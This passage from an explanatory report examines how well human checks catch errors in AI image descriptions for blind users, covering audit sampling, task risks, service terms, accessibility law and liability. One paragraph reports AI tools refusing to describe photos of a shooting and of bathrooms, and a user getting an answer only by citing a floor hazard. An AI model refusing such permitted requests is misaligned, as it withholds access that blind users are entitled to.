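These results are probably better than a description service could expect. Every note went to a transcriptionist, so s was 1. The transcriptionist could replay the recording, whereas an interpreter can't get more detail out of a blurred photo. Half of the notes took more than an hour to come back, while an interpreter may have half a minute. Zhou and colleagues may also have undercounted the errors. Two people checked a sample of the notes solely for errors, with no user waiting, and each missed more than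 a fifth of the errors the other found, though most of these were minor.

### How a service could measure itself

A service could estimate its remaining error rate by planting known errors among the descriptions its interpreters check, having someone re-check a sample of approved descriptions, and examining a random sample of the descriptions that nobody sent for checking.

| Audit | What it measures | Sample | Precision, with 95% confidence |
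|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Detection rate | 140 errors | Within 5 points, if the rate is about 90% |
| Blind re-checks of approvals | Share of approvals that are wrong | 300 approvals | Below 1%, if the re-checks find no errors |
| Random audit of unsent descriptions | Share of unsent descriptions that are wrong | 200 descriptions | Within 5 points, if the share is about 16% |

The standard formula for the number of planted errors needed is n = 1.96² × d(1 − d) ÷ margin². With d at 0.9 and a margin of 0.05, n is 138. If the service plants one error in every hundred checks, reaching that number takes about 14,000 checks, but only about 140 of them are extra work.

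The 140 errors also need to be spread over many interpreters. Some interpreters catch more errors than others, so ten errors shown to one person provide less information than ten shown to different people. Kohli's formula also applies here. If 14 interpreters see ten errors each, and results from the same interpreter have a correlation of 0.1, the 140 errors provide about as much information as 74 independent ones, and the margin of error grows to nearly 7 points.

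Detection rates measured with planted errors tend to be too high. To plant an error, the service has to know the right answer, so it will use photos that somebody could read. In the example with easy and hard photos, planting errors only on the easy ones would give a detection rate of 97.5% instead of the true 90%. The service could avoid this by asking volunteers to photograph packages it already knows, including some badly lit and blurred shots, and by reporting results for the hard photos separately.

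If a re-check of 300 approvals finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%, because at a 1% rate the chance of drawing 300 in a row without an error would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A smaller sample with no errors can't rule out higher rates. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a paper on AI code review, reports a second look at 40 decisions that found no disagreement, and estimates that the true rate could still be as high as 7%. A second AI model did the re-checking, so the agreement didn't rule out errors that both models shared.

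The bound also applies only to the mix of descriptions in the sample. If 10 of the 300 approved descriptions concern medicine doses and all 10 are right, up to about 26% of approved dose descriptions could still be wrong. A service that wants the same bound for doses needs a sample of 300 approved dose descriptions.

Re-checkers share the first checker's weaknesses, so they miss some of the same errors. In the earlier example of easy and hard photos, 3.3% of approvals are wrong, but an equally skilled colleague who re-checked all of them would find errors in only 2.2%. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* describes the same problem in dental X-rays, where researchers often judge an AI against a human reader who misses some of the disease. In the review's worst example, the AI's real detection rate is 8.4 percentage points lower if it misses the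 same cases as the reader than if their misses are unrelated. The remedy is to give the re-checker better evidence than the first checker had, such as a second photo or the manufacturer's picture of the package.

Comparing two interpreters' results may be a cheaper way to estimate how many errors both missed, but *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) shows that the usual estimate is only a minimum when two reviewers tend to miss the same things. This estimate multiplies the number of errors that only the first found by the number that only the second found, then divides by the number that both found. In the example, each interpreter finds 169 errors that the other misses, and both find 2,081. The estimate is therefore about 14 errors missed by both, while the actual number is 81.

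*Multi-Agent Screening* also compares a random audit with an extra reviewer. In its imaginary example, three AI reviewers pick 200 of 1,000 conference papers for human experts to read and miss at least 150 good papers among the other 800. A fourth AI reviewer of the same kind would find at most 30 of the missed papers, while a random audit of 192 of the 800 would find at least 36 on average. Only the audit shows how many good papers the reviewers missed. It would take nearly all of the experts' remaining time, though, and the fourth reviewer might take much less of it.

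A description service can find s only by auditing descriptions that users didn't send. In the example, a sample of 200 would put the share of these that are wrong between about 11% and 21%. Combined with the 1,250 wrong descriptions that users did send, this would put s between about 0.43 and 0.6. This audit is also the most intrusive, because a stranger looks at photos that their owners never chose to show anyone. The service would need users' permission, and people who agree may photograph fewer private things than people who refuse, so medicines and bank letters could be underrepresented.

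The work is modest. Interpreters would spend about an hour and a half on the planted errors, at 36 seconds each. Even at ten minutes each, careful auditors would need about 83 hours for the other 500 descriptions, or roughly two working weeks for one person.

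## Which tasks human checking is reliable enough for

A service can use audits to measure how often its checked descriptions are wrong, but somebody still has to decide what error rate is acceptable for each task. A description of a family photo seldom needs a check, while one used to identify a food allergen or a medicine dose always does, though there is often a better source than the photo. No check makes a description safe to rely on when crossing a street.

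### Four tasks compared

Human checks can be available on request, as with Aira Verify, or mandatory, so that nobody acts on the AI's answer until a person has confirmed it. No description service for blind people is known to require checks, so for now users can only make them mandatory by setting that rule for themselves.

| Task | Cost of an error | Time available | Other ways to confirm | What fits |
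|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family photo | Usually small and easy to put right | Days | Ask somebody who was there | No check, or one on request |
| Food allergen | Possibly fatal, and not always for the user | Minutes | The maker's ingredient list, shop staff | A mandatory check, plus a second source for a severe allergy |
| Medicine label | Serious, and may go unnoticed for weeks | Minutes or hours | A talking label, a pharmacist | A talking label, or else a mandatory check |
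| Street crossing | Possibly fatal | Seconds | Traffic sounds, an audible signal, a cane or guide dog | Another method, because no check is fast enough |

McDonnall, in *Remote Sighted Assistance App Use and Thoughts About "Sighted" Assistance*, quotes a Be My AI user who collects descriptions of photos from friends and family as "the equivalent of my photo album". If an interpreter checked ten such photos a day and each check took two minutes, the user would wait about 120 hours a year. Many of the faults in descriptions aren't factual. Seven of Tang and colleagues' participants complained of gushing descriptions, in which every room was "beautiful" and every sofa "cozy". An interpreter can confirm that there is a sofa, but her opinion of how cosy it looks is no more authoritative than the AI's. A relative may be more help. One participant said his sister could convey an animal's size by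 comparing it with the cat they grew up with. An interpreter's check is more useful when a mistake would embarrass someone, such as when the user is choosing a photo for a funeral programme.

The dangerous error with an allergen is failing to mention it. Suppose a household opens 250 new packages a year, 25 of them contain the allergen, and the AI misses it on one in ten of those. That makes 2.5 dangerous answers a year. If the user sends half of those answers to an interpreter who catches nine in ten of the errors, about 1.4 a year remain. If the interpreter checks every package, one remains every four years. That rate may be acceptable if the allergen causes a stomach ache, but not if it could kill somebody.

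Someone with a severe allergy therefore needs a second source that doesn't depend on the photo, such as the maker's ingredient list, which some apps can find from the barcode. If the lookup also missed one allergen in ten, for unrelated reasons, the two checks would both miss an allergen once every 40 years. But the database may list an old recipe, and a respondent in Hanuschock and Silverman's survey analysis said that an app sometimes couldn't read packages from discount shops such as Aldi.

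The user also has to tell the interpreter which allergen to look for and send her a photo of the ingredients, because when she approves "pear halves in light syrup", she confirms only what is on the front of the can.

For prescription medicines, a talking label such as ScripTalk is better than a checked description, because glare and bad framing don't affect its radio tag. The tag can still be wrong if the pharmacy enters the wrong dose or sticks it on the wrong bottle. A box of ibuprofen from a supermarket shelf has no such tag, so the user needs a pharmacist or an interpreter.

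A mandatory human check of new medicines adds little waiting because they are rare. At two new medicines a month and two minutes per check, a user waits 48 minutes a year. The main difficulty is getting a photo that shows the dose, so a live call to a trained interpreter is better than a check of one photo. The interpreter can read out the dose, but a pharmacist has to judge whether the medicine suits someone with asthma.

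Human checking is too slow for crossing a street. Walking across a 12-metre road takes about nine seconds, while the reported time for a check with Aira Verify is half a minute. Even an interpreter who is already watching responds with some delay, and a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres each second. A phone pointed straight ahead also doesn't show traffic coming from the side. Blind pedestrians instead listen to the traffic, use a cane or guide dog and, where available, follow signals that beep or vibrate when the walk sign is on. They still need to listen when using these signals, which don't guarantee that the cars have stopped.

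### What the services advise and forbid

The services recommend human confirmation in general terms. Aira's *In Case You Missed It* says that Verify enhances "user confidence and accuracy". Its app listing suggests using Verify "for added confidence" and lists labels, signs, printed menus and outfits among the popular uses of Aira's AI. Neither text gives an accuracy figure, and "labels" could include those on soup cans or heart pills. Added confidence helps users only if the approvals are reliable enough to justify it, and in the worked example where users chose what to send, about one approval in seven was wrong.

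Be My Eyes' *Terms of Service* (2026), which took effect in February for new users and in March for existing ones, added express restrictions on the use of AI. Users agree not to rely on Be My AI to read a prescription dosage or check food for something they are allergic to, and not to make it the "sole decision source" for anything that could cause harm. If they do so anyway, the company strongly urges them to have a human review the answer first.

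It is hard to see who that human could be, because the same terms forbid using the service, including its volunteers, for any critical purpose that could affect health or safety. They also forbid sharing health information, except with a trusted member of the user's own group in the app or with a company that offers support through it. A user who follows the advice about human review by showing a volunteer a medicine bottle therefore breaks two other rules. The safest reading is that the reviewer should be someone outside the app, such as a pharmacist or a neighbour.

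Such bans probably change the company's legal position more than users' behaviour. Before the new terms, nearly half of Garg and colleagues' respondents said they would rely mainly on AI for medication labels. People who need to know a dose at night may have no other way to check it.

Both companies restrict help with street crossings, but Be My Eyes is stricter. It tells users not to cross a street with help from either volunteers or AI, because there are too many variables. Aira's *Our Terms of Service* (2021) allows its interpreters, whom it calls agents, to give the colour of the light and describe the layout, but not to say whether it is safe to cross. Once the user steps into the road, the interpreter stays quiet unless asked, so that the user can listen. Syracuse University's website still carried Aira's wording in September 2026.

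Aira's rule also makes sense for tasks other than street crossings. The interpreter reports what she sees, and the user, described in Aira's terms as "the expert and the decision-maker", combines it with what he hears. This depends on the user knowing how far to trust the report, since a traffic light can change while the interpreter is speaking.

### Who should set the acceptable error

In a report from the American Foundation for the Blind, Hanuschock and Silverman ask developers to make AI tools more consistently accurate and to give users realistic expectations, so that people don't rely too heavily on AI for transport safety or medical information. In another of the foundation's reports, Silverman and colleagues add that users, such as blind people listening to image descriptions, need ways to confirm what an AI tells them. They suggest teaching users to assess accuracy while they are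 setting up the tool. Neither report proposes a maximum error rate or a compulsory check.

Tang and colleagues object to treating accuracy as the main goal. Their participants usually wanted an answer that was "good enough", which depended on the purpose, the time available, the effort of finding out more and whether a mistake could be undone. Someone sorting pills needs a lower error rate than someone sorting tins, so a developer who sets one acceptable rate for all labels would suit neither. Chen and colleagues' tool similarly lets users hear where several descriptions disagree and leaves the judgement to them.

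Other users value AI because it spares them from asking sighted people. One of McDonnall's respondents called Be My AI "another layer of dignity" because it allowed more anonymity. A man told Tang and colleagues that it had "drastically cut down" his calls to volunteers. A woman in the same study found that some sighted helpers assumed she couldn't do things because of her age, and described everything when she wanted one small detail. If a person had to check every important description, she would have to deal with such helpers again.

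Few people want AI for everything. When McDonnall asked users of remote-assistance apps in 2023 whether they preferred help from a human or an AI, 69.2% said it depended on the task, 28.2% preferred a human and 2.6% preferred AI. Better models may have increased the share who prefer AI since then. She asked only people who already used these apps, most of which offered human help, so her sample may leave out those who most dislike asking a person for help.

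None of these groups recommends relying on an unchecked description for anything dangerous. They disagree about who should decide what is dangerous and whether software may withhold an answer until a person has confirmed it.

Blind participants in Tang and colleagues' study had asked AI tools about photos of a shooting and of bathrooms, and the tools had refused to answer. "Everybody else in my world can see it," said one woman, who wanted the same access. A man got Be My AI to describe a bathroom only after he mentioned that bumps on the floor might be a hazard. Hanuschock and Silverman therefore ask developers not to censor descriptions without the user's consent. A mandatory human check is milder than a refusal because the user gets an answer once the check is done, but if no interpreter is free at three in the morning, the user gets no answer.

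Respondents in Silverman and colleagues' survey wanted human review to stay central where the stakes are high. One had contested an automated system's denial of a healthcare claim, and a human reviewer approved the claim. That reviewer protected the respondent from someone else's decision. But a blind woman who asks an AI what is in a can is making her own decision. A compulsory check restricts her by making her wait for a second reader, which sighted people don't have to do even though they also misread labels.

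This is a strong argument for leaving the choice to users, but it has two weaknesses. People can accept a risk only if they know roughly how big it is, and no service publishes an error rate for medicine labels. The risk may also fall on somebody else, such as the husband with the peach allergy, who has not agreed to rely on his wife's app.

A reasonable compromise would be for the app to withhold answers about doses and allergens until a person has confirmed them, but let users turn this check off. The settings screen should show the measured error rate for that kind of label, so that users know roughly what risk they are accepting, and the app should mark every unconfirmed answer as unchecked. Leaving the choice to users means that some would turn the check off after a few dozen correct answers and later be misled by a wrong one. Those who cook for other people or give them medicine have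 less reason to turn it off.

### What the law requires

Most existing law applies to organisations that give information to blind people, and little of it covers an app that someone chooses to use at home.

Under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), public bodies and businesses may have to provide help with printed information, such as a qualified reader. For state and local governments, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 35.104 Definitions* defines a qualified reader as a person who can read "effectively, accurately, and impartially using any necessary specialized vocabulary". The Justice Department's explanation, reprinted in *Qualified reader* on the disability-access website Corada, leaves "effectively" and "accurately" to their ordinary dictionary meanings, so the law sets no error rate.

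The definition still requires a person, so a city tax office that only told a blind resident to point an AI at the form would not have supplied a qualified reader, although it might meet its duty another way, such as with an accessible electronic form. An interpreter who read the form aloud over video could qualify if she knew the tax terms. It is less clear whether she would qualify if she only approved the AI's reading, because the definition concerns her ability, not how closely she checks. The reference to specialised vocabulary would also count against an editor who approves descriptions of molecules without knowing chemistry.

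A separate ADA rule will require the websites and apps of state and local governments to meet version 2.1 of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, an international standard, at its two lower levels, A and AA. The Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) gave each group of public bodies about one more year to comply. CTAS's *DOJ Extends WCAG 2.1 AA Compliance Deadlines for Local Governments*, a notice from a Tennessee advice service for counties, confirms that the standard itself has not changed.

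| Public body | Original deadline | Current deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Population of 50,000 or more | 24 April 2026 | 26 April 2027 |
| Smaller population, or a special district | 26 April 2027 | 26 April 2028 |

The Department of Justice issued this as an interim rule and asked for comments, so the dates could move again.

The guidelines require a text alternative that serves the same purpose as the image, with a few exceptions such as pure decoration. This applies whether a person or an AI wrote the text, and the guidelines don't require a person to check it. A false description fails the standard because it doesn't serve the image's purpose. But automatic testing tools mostly detect missing alt text, so a fluent description of the wrong chart would pass. A public body that wants to know whether its AI-written alt text complies therefore needs somebody to compare it with the images.

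Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or stop the system. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, and no description app has a mandatory check of this kind.

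An ordinary description app probably falls outside Article 14. The Act's list of high-risk uses covers areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing, where organisations use AI to make decisions about people. Reading a label aloud to a user isn't on the list. AI systems can also count as high-risk if they are products that need an outside assessor's approval before sale, such as certain medical devices. An app sold specifically for reading doses might fall into this category, but an app whose terms forbid medical use is less likely to.

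The list does include systems for recognising emotions, and some of the people in Hanuschock and Silverman's analysis used descriptions to learn the mood of people in photos. An app marketed for that purpose might come under Article 14, depending on how it works and whether an exemption applies. An app that only reports a visible smile probably would not. The law could therefore require more oversight for inferring someone's mood than for reading a prescription, because lawmakers were worried about use by employers and police, not by blind people at home.

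Even where Article 14 applies, it requires only that effective oversight be possible. It sets no minimum detection rate for checkers and doesn't entitle private users to a checker.

### Who answers for an approved error

If the interpreter approves "200 mg, one or two tablets" and the man takes two 400 mg tablets and ends up in hospital, he would bear most of the loss under the services' terms.

Under Aira's terms, the company doesn't guarantee the accuracy of what its agents tell users, and users remain "completely and entirely responsible" for their actions and safety. The terms define an agent as a person or an "autonomous bot", so the same disclaimer could cover mistakes by both the AI and the interpreter. The terms date from August 2021, before Aira Verify existed, and Aira may have revised them since.

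Those terms also limit Aira's total liability to what the user paid in the twelve months before the claim. A subscriber who paid $50 a month could recover at most $600. Verify is free, even for people without a subscription, so a user who had never paid Aira could not recover anything.

Users are in an even worse position if someone else is harmed, because they agree to cover Aira's losses from claims arising from their use of the service. If an interpreter approved a wrong ingredient list and a dinner guest sued Aira, the company could try to make the blind host pay.

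Be My Eyes disclaims responsibility for advice from both volunteers and Be My AI, and caps its liability for any matter at $10,000. Users also give up all claims for harm caused by the AI's answers, on behalf of themselves and "everyone connected with you". A user probably cannot waive a spouse's right to sue by installing an app.

Be My Eyes' terms also give some protection to volunteers who make honest mistakes. Users can't claim indirect or consequential losses from each other unless the conduct was intentional, criminal or grossly negligent. This doesn't rule out claims for direct losses, and lawyers could argue over whether a hospital bill is one. Some protection is sensible, since few people would volunteer if a misread digit could cost them their savings. A company that pays trained interpreters and advertises their confirmation has a weaker case for the same protection.

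Both companies acknowledge that some places don't allow all of these limits, so a court might set parts of them aside. Until one does, the person least able to see the error bears most of the consequences, and a service loses little by not measuring its detection rate.

A service could change this by promising to compensate users for errors its interpreters approve. If one approval in a thousand caused harm, at an average cost of $100, the promise would add ten cents to the cost of each check, compared with about 27 cents for the interpreter's time in the earlier staffing estimate. Rare but very large claims, such as those for a death from an allergic reaction, could make the added cost much higher. To set the price, the company or its insurer would have to find out how often approvals are wrong for soup, allergens and medicine separately.
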